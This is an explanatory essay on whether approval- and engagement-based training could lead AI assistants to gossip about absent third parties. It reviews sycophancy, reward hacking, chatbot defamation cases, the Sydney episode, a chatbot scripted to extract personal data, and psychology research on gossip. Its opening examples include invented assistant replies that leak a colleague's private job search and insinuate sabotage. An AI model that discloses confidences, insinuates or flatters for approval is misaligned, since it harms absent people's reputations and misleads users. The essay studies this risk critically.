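# Could Engagement Optimization Teach AI Assistants to Trade in Disclosures About Third Parties?

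## The question and the terms it needs

Gossip is talk about an absent person that goes beyond common knowledge and judges them, usually unfavourably. People gossip everywhere, and psychologists study it partly because it seems to bring gossipers closer together. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now talk with very many people, often about their bosses, partners and friends. The companies that make these assistants train them partly on signs that users liked their answers. Some also tune their products so that people use them more, which is called engagement optimization. The question is whether such training could teach an assistant to offer users secrets and unflattering judgments about other people, simply because users respond well to them.

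### Three replies about one colleague

Suppose a user, Maya, tells an assistant that her colleague Daniel has missed a deadline on a report they share. She asks for help with a message to him. Here are three replies, all invented:

- "I can draft that. Between you and me, Daniel has been interviewing elsewhere since March, and he's stopped pulling his weight. I wouldn't tell anyone else this."
- "I can draft that. Interesting that his delays keep landing on the projects with your name on them. But you know him better than I do."
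- "Here's a draft that gives the new date and asks what he still needs. I only have your side of this, so it may help to ask what held him up."

Daniel is the third party here, someone others talk about who takes no part in the conversation. The reply about his interviews contains a disclosure because it tells the listener something new about a person. "Between you and me" makes the disclosure a confidence, something the assistant presents as private and meant only for this listener. It is also gossip, because "stopped pulling his weight" is a judgment.

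The remark about Daniel's delays contains no information Maya could check. It is an insinuation, meaning that it suggests something discreditable (that Daniel is undermining her) without asserting it. If she objects, there is no claim to take back. The reply that asks what held him up is neutral.

These terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. For example, "Daniel is on leave until Thursday" is a disclosure but not gossip. Whether a statement is gossip also doesn't depend on whether it is true. The assistant might have leaked Daniel's interviews from a mailbox it can search, or it might have slandered him by making them up, and Maya has no way to tell which.

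Scholars disagree about what counts as gossip. The management researcher James Greenslade-Yeats, who reviewed 184 academic articles on gossip, contrasts two junior employees grumbling in a corridor about an overbearing manager with two managers talking off the record about a weak employee. Both conversations fit the traditional definition, but people usually call only the first one gossip. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) uses a looser definition that includes any evaluative talk about an absent third party, even if it repeats common knowledge. Even with a written rubric, the study's two human annotators scored only 0.53 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Any measured rate of gossip in assistants will reflect some of this ambiguity.

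The bare definition also covers statements that nobody would want an assistant to withhold. Suppose Maya pastes in a message from a stranger who promises to double her savings by Friday. A reply that calls the stranger a probable fraudster judges an absent person and goes beyond common knowledge. But Maya could lose money, and the reply can point to the lines that reveal the scheme. An answer about a minister's criminal conviction is even easier to justify if it cites the court record, which anyone can look up.

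Abuse is the hard case because the assistant hears only one side and the stakes are high. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares advice from four language models with the top-rated community replies to 11,565 posts. In one post, the writer's partner monitors her location and restricts her friendships. In the top-rated reply, a community member called this "textbook abuse" and told her to leave. One model's reply included a question about whether she had tried "an open conversation" about how his behaviour made her feel. Community members also heard only one side, and they prize bluntness, so their verdict is not a gold standard. Still, a reply that won't name what she describes fails her, and a developer who trained an assistant to stay silent about third parties could expect more replies like it.

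A rough test is whether the user needs the judgment for a decision and whether the reply shows what the judgment is based on. Mentioning Daniel's job interviews fails this test because Maya only asked for a message. For disclosures, the source of the information also matters. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, contextual integrity, holds that whether information is private or shareable depends on the norms of the setting it came from. For example, Daniel can discuss his interviews openly with the recruiter while keeping them secret from his team.

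### How developers train an assistant

These assistants run on large language models. A model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict how each passage continues in an enormous body of text. That text includes advice columns, office chat and tabloids, so the model learns the phrasing of gossip from the start.

Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. Engineers first fine-tune the model on ideal replies written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines many signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the weight on each signal shapes the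 model's behaviour.

The scores are based on human ratings. Typically, paid annotators see two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. People can't rate every reply that reinforcement learning generates, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and use its scores in place of human ones. User feedback, such as a thumbs-up, comes from ordinary users instead. Meta trained a reward model on one kind, heart reactions, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Unlike annotators, who usually work from written guidelines, these users have none, and Maya might tap a heart because the reply took her side against Daniel.

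Before a release, many companies also run an A/B test, a live comparison that randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. OpenAI's tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test does not change the model itself, but it influences which version the company releases. User approval can therefore shape an assistant even if no reward signal includes it.

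Engagement means measured use of a product, such as messages sent, session length or reactions given. Retention is the share of users who are still active after a set time, such as thirty days. Engagement can be measured message by message. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of people who had frequent and long chatbot conversations, counts how many messages follow each one. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. This is a correlation, and users who are already absorbed may be both more likely to express romantic interest and slower to leave.

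Some engagement just means the product is useful. To separate out the rest, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable assistant behaviour, instructs its evaluator to flag tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage return visits "beyond what the user actually asked for". Its list includes cliffhangers and deliberately unresolved threads, so a half-told secret about Daniel would qualify.

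Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because it was sycophantic. OpenAI said the update went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Anger is often directed at someone outside the chat, but OpenAI did not report what the model wrote about such people.

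Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that the designers did not want. Gossip would count as reward hacking if it happened to raise user approval and nobody at the company intended that. If a company wanted a gossiping assistant, the same replies would be a product feature, and a better reward signal would not prevent them.

### Krueger and Osler's argument

Krueger and Osler (2025), two philosophers at the University of Exeter, make the most developed case that chatbots gossip. *AI Gossip* starts from the view that chatbots produce "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is text that looks true but comes from a source with no concern for whether it is. They argue that some of this text is, more specifically, gossip.

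On Krueger and Osler's account, gossip needs a speaker, a hearer and an absent subject. Its content must also be "juicy", a notion they take from the philosophers Alfano and Robinson, who attach two conditions to it. The information can't be common knowledge, which rules out "Karen works for an insurance company". It also typically involves the violation of a moral, legal or merely aesthetic norm, as in "I hear Carmen is a nightmare to work with". News that Devika has a bad cold is not juicy. Krueger and Osler add that gossip feels intimate because the hearer comes away feeling that the speaker picked out this titbit for them. They draw here on research on humans, such as the study by Eshin Jolly and Luke Chang described in Dartmouth's *Psst! Have You Heard That Gossip Isn’t All Bad?* (2021), which found that gossip helps people connect.

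The main example is Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. In February 2023 he published a two-hour conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which called itself Sydney. The story went viral, and Microsoft restricted the chatbot. In the following months, readers sent Roose screenshots of other chatbots giving hostile responses about him. When asked about him, Google's Gemini gave some biography, then criticized his "focus on sensationalism". Meta's Llama 3 produced several paragraphs of abuse ending in "I hate Kevin Roose". In a passage of his 2024 article that Longreads reprints, Roose suggests that the systems had learned to associate his name with the demise of a prominent chatbot.

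Krueger and Osler go further, claiming that no human had accused Roose of sensationalism or of manipulating Sydney, so the charges must have arisen among the bots and spread from one to the next. This is wrong, or at least much too strong. Within a week of the original story, the online magazine Pirate Wires had called it "dishonest in its framing and execution" and mocked Roose for coaxing a horror story out of a search tool. Bjarnason, in *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end*, reads the hostile answers as an echo of what people had written online. Roose's own experiment supports this reading. He hid flattering text on his website, and The Decoder reports that chatbots were praising him within days, though Roose acknowledged that this could be coincidence.

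The choice of example is also awkward, because Krueger and Osler's first condition excludes celebrity gossip and they themselves describe Roose as famous. The people in the screenshots had also asked for an opinion of him. So the case shows that a chatbot can produce an unflattering and unsupported judgment of an absent person, but it gives no reason to think that the pursuit of users' approval contributed to it.

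The original Sydney conversation may be closer to the worry. Fortune (2023) recounted that the chatbot professed love for Roose and claimed that he was "not happily married". The third party is his absent wife, and the chatbot disparaged his marriage to her while pressing its own claim on him. Training on engagement is one possible explanation, but not the most likely one. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, reads the transcript as improvised theatre, in which the chatbot extends whatever premise its partner supplies, and Roose had asked it to play its "shadow self". Microsoft's hidden instructions did call for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging", but those words were in a prompt and are not evidence of what the reward signals favoured.

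Krueger and Osler are mainly concerned about the person under discussion. They describe "technosocial" harms, which begin online and spread into offline life: a damaged reputation, quiet blacklisting by employers or landlords, shame, and the distress that follows. They cite an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely described as a convicted briber, and the law professor Jonathan Turley, about whom it fabricated a sexual harassment allegation, citing a nonexistent Washington Post article. These cases look more like defamation than gossip, and Krueger and Osler concede that the boundary is fuzzy. Here, as when an assistant talks to Maya, the person discussed has no chance to answer. Roose learned of the remarks about him only because other people told him, and Daniel would probably never find out.

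Krueger and Osler write that "we can imagine" designing AI to gossip as another way to secure emotional bonds between users and their bots. In the University of Exeter's public summary, *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*, Krueger states this as fact. Neither version gives evidence that any company has tried it, but the commercial motive is plausible. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companion apps, documents interface designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" for the product's benefit, and it finds that the platforms are developing ways to charge for the interaction.

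A chatbot's reply can feel meant for one particular user and create a sense of intimacy, whether or not the chatbot has any motive behind it. Identical prompts produce different replies for different users. Companies intend this, and they add memory of past conversations, adjustable personalities and voices that sound like a friend's. Krueger and Osler use this point to answer an obvious objection, which is that a chatbot has no wish to be anyone's friend and gives the same answer to anybody who asks about Kevin Roose, so nothing passes privately between speaker and hearer. They grant that chatbots aren't conscious but dispute that everyone gets the same answer.

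This reply to the point about sameness is only half convincing. A friendly tone and a remembered preference for bullet points are very different from a secret chosen for one listener. An assistant that can read Maya's files and remembers her quarrels with Daniel comes much closer to sharing one. Reinforcement learning provides a stronger answer to the point about motives than Krueger and Osler give. If users reward replies that contain confidences, training updates will make such replies more frequent, even if the system has no wish for closeness. Whether users do reward them is an empirical question. *AI Gossip* makes a conceptual argument and includes no training experiment or measurement of how users react.

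### The links in the chain

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained an assistant on approval or engagement and then measured whether it gossips more. The nearest is *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small language model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model was then given 1,000 Reddit posts describing a dispute and asking who was at fault. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the model cleared at-fault posters 3 to 4 percentage points more often. The increase was nearly the same for posters who asked for honesty as for those who made no request. Such disputes generally have another party, who loses something each time the poster is wrongly cleared. But the study measured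 only whether the reply cleared the poster, not whether it disparaged the other person or revealed anything about them.

Two further studies involve gossip but not training for approval. Hua and colleagues found gossip in 2.5% of sampled posts on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, compared with 35.4% on a Taiwanese forum for humans. They left open whether gossip bonds the agents in any way. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), the agents gossip because the researchers prompt them to write a public message about other players, as a means of sustaining cooperation.

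The worry is therefore a chain of separate claims, and it is only as likely as all of them together. Six links with an 80% chance each would all hold about 26% of the time if they were independent, which these are probably not. The numbers are only an illustration. The links are these:

1. Confidences and judgments about absent people have to make listeners like or trust the speaker more, at least under common conditions.
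2. The effect has to survive when the speaker is a machine, which has no friendship with Daniel to betray and no standing in the office to risk.
3. Users' liking has to show up in something the developer records, such as a thumbs-up or a return visit next week, and the developer has to use that record to train models or to choose between them.
4. Training has to come across the habit and spread it. Reinforcement learning strengthens replies that a model already produces now and then, so a model that never gossips gives it nothing to reward. The habit then has to carry over from the conversations in which it paid off to others.
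5. The assistant needs material about the third party, whether from a mailbox, its memory of earlier chats, the web, the user's own complaints or plain invention.
6. The developer's other reward signals and tests have to miss the habit or count for less than approval does. OpenAI believes that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check until the changes in the April 2025 update, taken together, weakened it.

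## How gossip and confidences bring people closer, and when they backfire

Training on approval could teach an assistant to gossip only if listeners warm to someone who shares secrets about a colleague or criticizes him behind his back. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the 1960s. Many of these experiments measured how students felt within minutes of an exchange, so they are better evidence about first impressions than about friendship.

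### Shared dislike

In the 1940s and 1950s the psychologist Fritz Heider argued that two people who feel the same way about a third party will tend to like each other, and he treated shared liking and shared dislike alike. In *Interpersonal chemistry through negativity* (2006), Bosson, Johnson and colleagues predicted that shared dislike would bring people closer than shared liking would. People usually hide their dislikes from strangers, so voicing one stands out and seems to reveal what the speaker is really like. Agreeing about it also unites speaker and listener against the disliked person, which might raise their self-esteem.

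In the first of two surveys, 120 students listed the likes and dislikes they remembered discovering in common with their closest friend or partner while getting to know them. Shared dislikes of people made up 15% of the average list, and shared likes of people 6%. The second survey asked 88 students about attitudes they currently shared with three close friends, and the figures were similar, at 16% and 5%. Dislikes may be easier to remember, however, and neither survey asked about acquaintances who never became friends. In both surveys, shared likes of things other than people, such as films and activities, made up more than half of the average list.

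The experiment aimed to establish cause and effect. Each of 97 students listened to a recording in which a student called Brad mentions his good grades and asks out a classmate, Melissa. The listener wrote down one thing they liked about Brad and one they disliked, and rated how strongly they felt about each. An experimenter then told the listener that they would soon meet another participant, who was in fact fictitious, and that this person had written down either the same like or the same dislike, chosen at random.

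Students who thought they shared a dislike with the stranger expected to feel closer to them than students who thought they shared a like, but the overall difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The difference was clear only among students whose opinion of Brad was weak, with a regression coefficient of 0.70 against 0.27 for the whole sample. Students with strong opinions expected to feel about equally close to the stranger in both cases.

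The experimenter relayed the stranger's opinion of Brad, and the students rated the stranger without ever meeting them, so nobody actually gossiped. The stranger always agreed with the students, so the experiment can't show how they would react to criticism of Brad that they didn't share. In all three studies, students rated shared likes as the better basis for closeness. This matters for anyone who plans to ask users what they like, because the students may have been wrong about themselves or reluctant to admit the appeal of a shared dislike.

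Follow-up work has cast doubt on the role of weak opinions. In *My Enemy's Enemy is My Friend* (2008), a master's thesis supervised by Bosson, Weaver ran a similar experiment about a professor. A shared dislike again produced more closeness than a shared like, but this time only among students who felt strongly. The shared dislike didn't make them feel they knew the stranger better, and it didn't affect their self-esteem.

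The original pattern returned in Weaver and Bosson's *I feel like I know you* (2011). Students who shared a weakly held dislike of a professor felt that they knew more about the stranger than students who shared a like. In a second study, the researchers manipulated how much students believed they knew about the stranger. Those who believed they knew a lot felt close anyway, and a shared mild dislike increased closeness only among those who believed they knew little. A condition that reverses between experiments by the same researchers is unreliable. The second study still suggests that shared dislike matters most early in an acquaintance, when the listener knows little else about the other person.

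Zorn, Mata and Alves (2022), in *Attitude similarity and interpersonal liking*, found the opposite of Bosson's main result. Across four studies with 402 participants, people liked those who shared their likes more than those who shared their dislikes. Their conclusion is about attitudes in general, so shared dislike of a person could still be an exception. Alternatively, agreement may account for nearly all of the liking, with negativity adding little.

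An older experiment suggests that a critic can win over a listener without sharing the listener's complaint. In *My enemy's enemy is my friend* (1968), Aronson and Cope had an experimenter treat students harshly or pleasantly. The students then overheard his supervisor criticize or praise him for something unrelated. Later, another person asked them to volunteer to make phone calls for the supervisor. Students whom the experimenter had treated harshly offered more help if the supervisor had criticized him. So if Maya is angry with Daniel, she may warm to someone who criticizes him for an unrelated reason.

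### Gossip in live conversation

Krueger and Osler's claim that gossip creates intimacy rests partly on an experiment with live groups. Jolly and Chang, in *Gossip drives vicarious learning and facilitates social connection*, had 954 people play an online game in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, players chose how much money to put into a common fund. In some games every player could exchange short private messages with one other player, and in the rest nobody could. At the end, players rated how they felt about each other. Chat partners gave each other 81 on average, while players in the same positions in the silent games gave each other 58. The difference is 0.67 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium to large.

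But the researchers varied whether players could chat privately, not whether they gossiped. Between 15% and 22% of messages concerned other players' behaviour, depending on how much of it the players could see for themselves, and more than a quarter were chit-chat. Jolly and Chang link the bonding mainly to chit-chat and self-disclosure, both of which they count as gossip. If gossip has to involve a judgment about an absent person, their main result shows only that strangers who talk privately come to like each other. They also found that the partners who liked each other most gave the most similar ratings of everyone else. That fits the idea that people bond over shared judgments, but the liking could equally have come first. Overall, the study is weak support for Krueger and Osler.

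Kim Peters and colleagues studied something closer to gossip itself in *Gossiping About Deviance* (2017). In two studies, each with just over 100 students, they showed pairs of strangers a short video of campus life in which someone dropped litter, cleaned up litter or ignored it. In the second study, they recorded the pairs talking about what they had seen. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Gossip May Create Community*, students who gossiped reported a stronger bond with their partner. But they had chosen to gossip, and pairs who got on well may simply have talked more. Gossip about the litterer and gossip about the person who cleaned up had similar effects on students' grasp of campus norms, so the gossip didn't have to be negative to be useful. Both partners had also watched the same video, so nobody disclosed anything.

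The best comparison comes from Melwani's doctoral dissertation, *A Little Bird Told Me So* (2012), which compared pairs who gossiped with pairs who talked about themselves and pairs who discussed a task. The gossiping pairs felt closer and cooperated more. They also reported more positive emotion and energy, but lower self-esteem. The lower self-esteem counts against the suggestion that shared dislike brings people together by making them feel better about themselves, as does Weaver's thesis, which found no change in self-esteem.

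### How much everyday talk is gossip

Experimenters choose what their participants hear, so Megan Robbins and Alex Karan recorded people's daily lives to find out how often they gossip. In five studies, 467 adults wore a portable listening device, and the researchers counted any talk about someone who wasn't present as gossip (UC Riverside, 2019). Robbins later told Sanford, in *Do Tell!*, that participants gossiped for an average of 52 minutes a day, or nearly 14% of their conversation. About 75% of the gossip was neutral, 15% negative and 9% positive. Under a narrower definition that requires a judgment, only about a quarter of those 52 minutes could qualify, including roughly eight minutes of negative talk.

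In a later study of 76 couples, Robbins and Chandler Spahr found that partners who gossiped together more were happier and rated their relationships more highly. But happy couples may talk more about everything, including other people.

The gossip people report themselves is more negative than the gossip in the recordings. For *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) texted 309 Dutch adults four times a day for ten days, asking each time about the last occasion they had passed on or received information about someone absent. Of 5,284 reports, 36% were negative, 33% positive and 32% neutral. When Martinescu, Peters and Beersma (2022) collected stories of workplace gossip from 522 people, most were negative, and they were more often about the target's warmth and morality than about competence. Self-reports probably leave out remarks that are too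 dull to remember, such as that someone is at the dentist.

People also choose what to pass on. In *Ironic effects of prosocial gossip in driving inaccurate social perceptions*, Grayson, Feinberg and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 216 players of a similar money game could each write a note about another player. In the first round, 21 players had kept all their money and 56 had given everything, yet 117 of the 183 notes were negative. New participants who read the notes concluded that the groups had been more selfish than they were. Someone who heard only true gossip about an office could therefore end up with too low an opinion of it.

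### Confidences

When someone shares a confidence, they also show that they trust the listener. Most of the relevant research is on secrets people share about themselves. *Self-Disclosure and Liking*, a 1994 meta-analysis by Nancy Collins and Lynn Miller, found that listeners tend to like people who disclose intimate things, and that people disclose more to those they already like and come to like those they have disclosed to. The strength of these links varied with the kind of disclosure and how researchers had studied it.

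Taking turns disclosing things seems to bring people closer. In a 2013 study by Susan Sprecher and colleagues, some pairs of strangers took turns, while in other pairs one person disclosed and the other listened. The pairs who took turns liked each other more, even after the other pairs had swapped roles so that everyone had disclosed.

People come to like those they confide in, so Maya may grow fond of an assistant simply by telling it about her week, regardless of what it says about Daniel. A test of whether gossip pleases users would have to separate the effect of the assistant's gossip from the effect of users confiding in it.

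It is a stretch to apply these findings to secrets about someone else. A person who admits their own failure gives the listener some power over them, whereas a person who reveals Daniel's job search mostly puts Daniel at risk, though they also trust the listener not to repeat it. The listener may well conclude that the speaker would reveal the listener's secrets too. Neither Bosson and colleagues nor Jolly and Chang compared the same remark with and without a request for secrecy, so it is still a guess that "between you and me" pleases a listener.

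### Insinuation

In the classic experiments on insinuation, reported in *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues had people read newspaper headlines about political candidates. Some headlines accused a candidate of, for example, having links to the Mafia, while others only asked whether he did. The questions damaged readers' impressions of the candidate nearly as much as the accusations did, and even denials did some harm. Readers gave less weight to an accusation from a disreputable newspaper, but the source mattered less when the headline was a question. So an insinuation can hurt Daniel even if nobody vouches for it. However, the experiments measured opinions of the candidate, not of whoever wrote the headline.

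*The Logic of Indirect Speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) proposes a reason for speakers to prefer hints. If a driver hints at a bribe without knowing whether the police officer is honest, a corrupt officer can accept, while an honest one has too little evidence for an arrest. The paper deals with bribes, threats and sexual propositions, but the same reasoning might also apply to gossip. A speaker who openly criticizes Daniel will please Maya if she dislikes him and put her off if she doesn't. If the speaker only hints, Maya can join in or let it pass. Hinting would then be the safer way to win approval from many listeners whose opinions the speaker doesn't know.

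Gossip phrased as worry is closely related to insinuation, and Reynolds, Maner and Baumeister tested it directly in four studies of women's gossip with 1,709 participants. PsyPost's *Women’s gossip disguised as concern harms reputations while protecting the gossiper* reports that participants found a woman more trustworthy and likeable when she expressed concern than when she delivered the same gossip neutrally or maliciously. The target's reputation still suffered, particularly as a romantic prospect. An assistant might say "I'm a little worried about how Daniel is coping", which Maya could easily take for ordinary courtesy.

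### The cost to the speaker

Gossip can also make a speaker less popular. Bosson and colleagues call revealing a dislike a "gamble" because the speaker gains a lot if the listener agrees but makes a poor impression otherwise. They cite a 1977 study by Folkes and Sears, in which people preferred someone who spoke well of politicians, films and cities to someone more critical.

Listeners may even attribute to the speaker the faults he describes in others. In 1998 John Skowronski and colleagues showed people photographs of speakers alongside the speakers' descriptions of what somebody else had done. Participants who read about someone kicking a puppy, for example, later rated the speaker as more cruel. The researchers called this effect spontaneous trait transference. It occurred even when participants had no logical reason to connect the speaker with the trait, which suggests that it comes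 from simple association rather than from reasoning about what kind of person tells such stories. Positive traits transfer in the same way, so someone who describes a colleague's kindness should seem a little kinder.

Trust suffers more clearly than liking does. In Melwani's second study, which followed 113 teams, members who gossiped struck their teammates as less trustworthy. Members seemed more competent the more central they were to their team's gossip, up to a point, after which they seemed less competent. Teams that gossiped about their own members cooperated less and felt less safe speaking up, while teams that gossiped about outsiders cooperated more. People can enjoy someone's company without telling them anything important, which may explain why gossip brought the laboratory pairs closer but made these team members less trusted.

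Listeners are more forgiving of gossip that is useful to them. Testori and colleagues' *Punishing or praising gossipers* describes a study by Peters and Kashima in which people trusted gossipers more when the gossip helped them judge the target's morality than when it helped them judge the target's competence. A warning that Daniel takes credit for other people's work should therefore earn the gossiper more trust than a complaint that he is slow.

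Outside the laboratory, people seem to choose their listeners with these risks in mind. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants in the Dutch study by Dores Cruz and colleagues valued their relationship with the person they gossiped with at 71 and their relationship with the target at 48. They valued the target about 21 points less when the gossip was about the target breaking a social rule. They rated 63% of the gossip they received as definitely true, and a conflict of interest between the gossiper and the target made them only slightly more sceptical. A human gossiper usually knows whose side the listener is on, whereas an assistant may have only the user's message to go by.

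### Testing the conditions on an assistant

The findings on people suggest when a listener will be pleased, and an experimenter could test each condition with pairs of replies or situations that differ in one respect. Suppose Maya asks for a message about the missed deadline and every reply contains the same competent draft. The predictions would be these:

- If Maya has already complained about Daniel, an unflattering remark about him should raise her rating of the reply. If she has spoken warmly of him, the same remark should lower it, and a hint should lower it less than an open criticism.
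- A remark that helps her decide how far to rely on Daniel should please her more than one about his private life.
- "I'm a little worried about how Daniel is coping" should do better than "Daniel isn't coping".
- Adding "I wouldn't tell anyone else this" to a disclosure should raise her rating if the research on self-disclosure carries over. It should lower her rating if she starts to wonder what the assistant tells others about her.
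- Criticism of a supplier whom she has never met should put her off less than criticism of a teammate.
- Any advantage of shared dislike should be largest in her first conversations with the assistant and shrink as she gets used to it.

The comparison would need a reply that sympathizes with Maya but contains nothing against Daniel, because agreement alone makes people like each other. A reply that mentions something good about Daniel would also be worth including, given the evidence on trait transference.

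The experimenter should also measure trust separately from liking, for example by asking Maya a week later whether she would let the assistant read her email. If Melwani's two results both carry over, Maya would rate the assistant higher on the day it gossiped but be more guarded with it afterwards. A developer who recorded only the thumbs-up would train the assistant on the higher rating without knowing that Maya trusted it less.

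## Whether people respond the same way to a machine that gossips

Maya may react differently to criticism of Daniel when it comes from an assistant, which has never met him and risks nothing by criticising him. The few experiments in which a machine gossiped to people used robots. Studies of chatbots cover related behaviour, such as swapping personal stories or hinting at something they haven't said.

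### Robots that gossip

The most direct test is a Yale study, *The Effects of a Gossiping Robot on Team Cohesion* (Limprayoon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), in which 38 people helped a small humanoid robot called Nao with a card game. Between rounds the robot made scripted small talk about holidays, dancing and films. In the ninth of ten rounds it made a remark about the experimenter, whom the participant had just met. Half the participants heard that she brings snacks for her labmates and is "so kind", while the other half heard that she talks behind her labmates' backs and is "so mean". Everyone filled in questionnaires before and after the game, and the researchers analysed data from 17 people in each group.

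On a seven-point scale of closeness to the robot, the group that heard praise rose from 1.76 to 2.59, a significant increase. The group that heard criticism rose from 2.06 to 2.59, which was not significant. The researchers conclude that positive gossip can help people bond with a robot. But both groups finished at the same score, and the difference between their increases was far from significant (p = 0.4). The same was true of their sense of belonging (p = 0.2) and, less clearly, of their trust in the robot's competence (p = 0.1). The study also had no group that heard no gossip, so ten rounds of cards and chat may have made people feel closer to the robot whatever it said about the experimenter.

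The clearest result is about moral trust, which covers qualities such as honesty. On a scale from 0 to 5, it fell from 3.61 to 2.92 in the group that heard criticism and rose slightly, from 3.00 to 3.22, in the other. This difference between the groups was significant and agrees with Melwani's finding that team members trusted gossips less. However, the group that heard criticism happened to start higher, so part of the fall may be a drift back towards the average. The robot also accused the experimenter of talking behind people's backs while doing so itself, and participants may have disliked the hypocrisy more than the gossip. Of the 17 participants who heard the criticism, 15 said they trusted the robot's card choices beforehand, and 15 said so afterwards.

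The experiment by Limprayoon and colleagues also tested negative gossip under unfavorable conditions, because participants had no grievance against the experimenter and no use for the information. Based on the research on people, we would expect them to respond poorly to a human who made the same remark, so the experiment doesn't show that listeners hold machines to a different standard.

Negativity from a talking robot can also affect how people feel about each other and about the robot. *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments in which pairs of strangers answered personal questions and a robot agreed or disagreed with each of them. In the first, with 172 museum visitors, a talking Nao robot that kept disagreeing left the pair feeling more distant from each other, and they rated it as less warm and less competent than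 an agreeable one. The second used 150 students and a lamp-shaped robot that could only nod or shake its head. These pairs felt closest when the robot disagreed with both of them, and the researchers suggest that it had become a "common enemy". Disagreeing with someone present is not gossip, but an assistant that converses fluently is more like the Nao than the lamp, and its criticism may have similar effects.

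Mitsuno, Yoshikawa and Ishiguro (2020), in *Robot-on-Robot Gossiping to Improve Sense of Human-Robot Conversation*, got a more favourable result with a different target. They wanted a robot that could hold users' interest over the long term. A robot can do this by bringing up earlier conversations, but that can expose private information about the user, so they had the robot gossip about another robot instead. Participants rated the gossiping robot higher for seeming to have a mind. It did better on empathy and intention to use only when participants made a two-way comparison, not when they used a rating scale. People asked to choose can express a preference too slight to change their ratings, so the effect on intended use may well be small.

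When a robot gossips about another robot, nobody's reputation suffers, so the main reason to disapprove is missing. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to gossip about Daniel. But it does show that designers have already tried using gossip to keep users interested, which Krueger and Osler only imagined.

Passing on a real person's secret is riskier for the machine. *CONFIDANT* (Tang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that overhears a teenager planning to sneak out to a party. If her father asks whether the robot has seen her and it tells him, she may trust it less, but he may get on with it better. The researchers built software that uses the topic, the people involved and other cues to determine whether a robot should repeat what it has heard. The 95 participants in their study rated a robot with this software as more trustworthy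 and more socially aware than one with no such controls.

As *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) notes, this was a video study, so the participants were onlookers rather than the worried father who gained from the leak. Their disapproval is a poor guide to how the person who wanted the information would react, and that person would be the one pressing the thumbs-up button.

### Keeping a robot's secret

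Confiding in someone works partly by placing an obligation on them. *Will People Keep the Secret of a Humanoid Robot?* tested whether a robot can create that obligation. In this 2015 study, 81 adults spent 20 minutes with a guide who showed them round a laboratory. The guide was either a highly sociable humanoid robot, the same robot with a more rudimentary manner, or a person as sociable as the robot in the first condition. The guide admitted a personal failing and asked the visitor to keep it secret. The experimenter later asked the visitor about it directly, with the robot present.

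Of the people who met the sociable robot, 59% kept its secret, compared with 67% for the human guide and 11% for the rudimentary robot. These percentages match 16, 18 and 3 people in groups of 27. The difference between the sociable robot and the human was not significant, but a gap of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected in groups this small. The difference between the two robots is too large to attribute to chance, and it suggests that a machine's manner strongly affects whether people keep its secret.

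This is good evidence that people can treat a secret from a machine as binding. It is weaker evidence that they enjoy being told one, because a person can keep a secret out of politeness, especially with the robot standing there. The secret was also about the robot itself. If the robot had revealed something about someone else in the laboratory, visitors might have felt less loyal to it, or more inclined to warn that person.

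### Chatbots that trade disclosures

Language models have made it easier to study the exchange of confidences. In the largest relevant trial, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots built on three open models, with four sets of instructions. The ordinary chatbot had no special instructions. The direct one asked for personal information at every turn, and the "user-benefits" one answered the user's question before asking. The reciprocal one also offered empathy, validated the user's feelings, promised confidentiality and told short stories "drawn from others' experiences".

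In the trial, the direct and user-benefits chatbots both drew out significantly more personal information than the reciprocal one, which beat only the ordinary chatbot. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), a press release about the trial, nevertheless describes the reciprocal chatbots as the most effective. The reciprocal chatbot's advantage was that people didn't mind it. They trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and rarely lied to it. The researchers confirmed that 40 people had given false details, of whom 33 had been talking to the direct or user-benefits chatbots and only 4 to the reciprocal one.

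The stories about other people are the part of the reciprocal script most relevant to gossip, but Zhan and colleagues didn't test them separately from the empathy and the promises. A few participants called the chatbot's relatable examples "inauthentic" and "unnecessary", while nobody complained about the supportive tone. The researchers suggest that a more sophisticated attacker might drop the stories for some users and rely on support alone. The trial therefore shows that a warm manner can get people to confide in a chatbot without losing their trust, but it gives no reason to attribute that effect to the stories about third parties.

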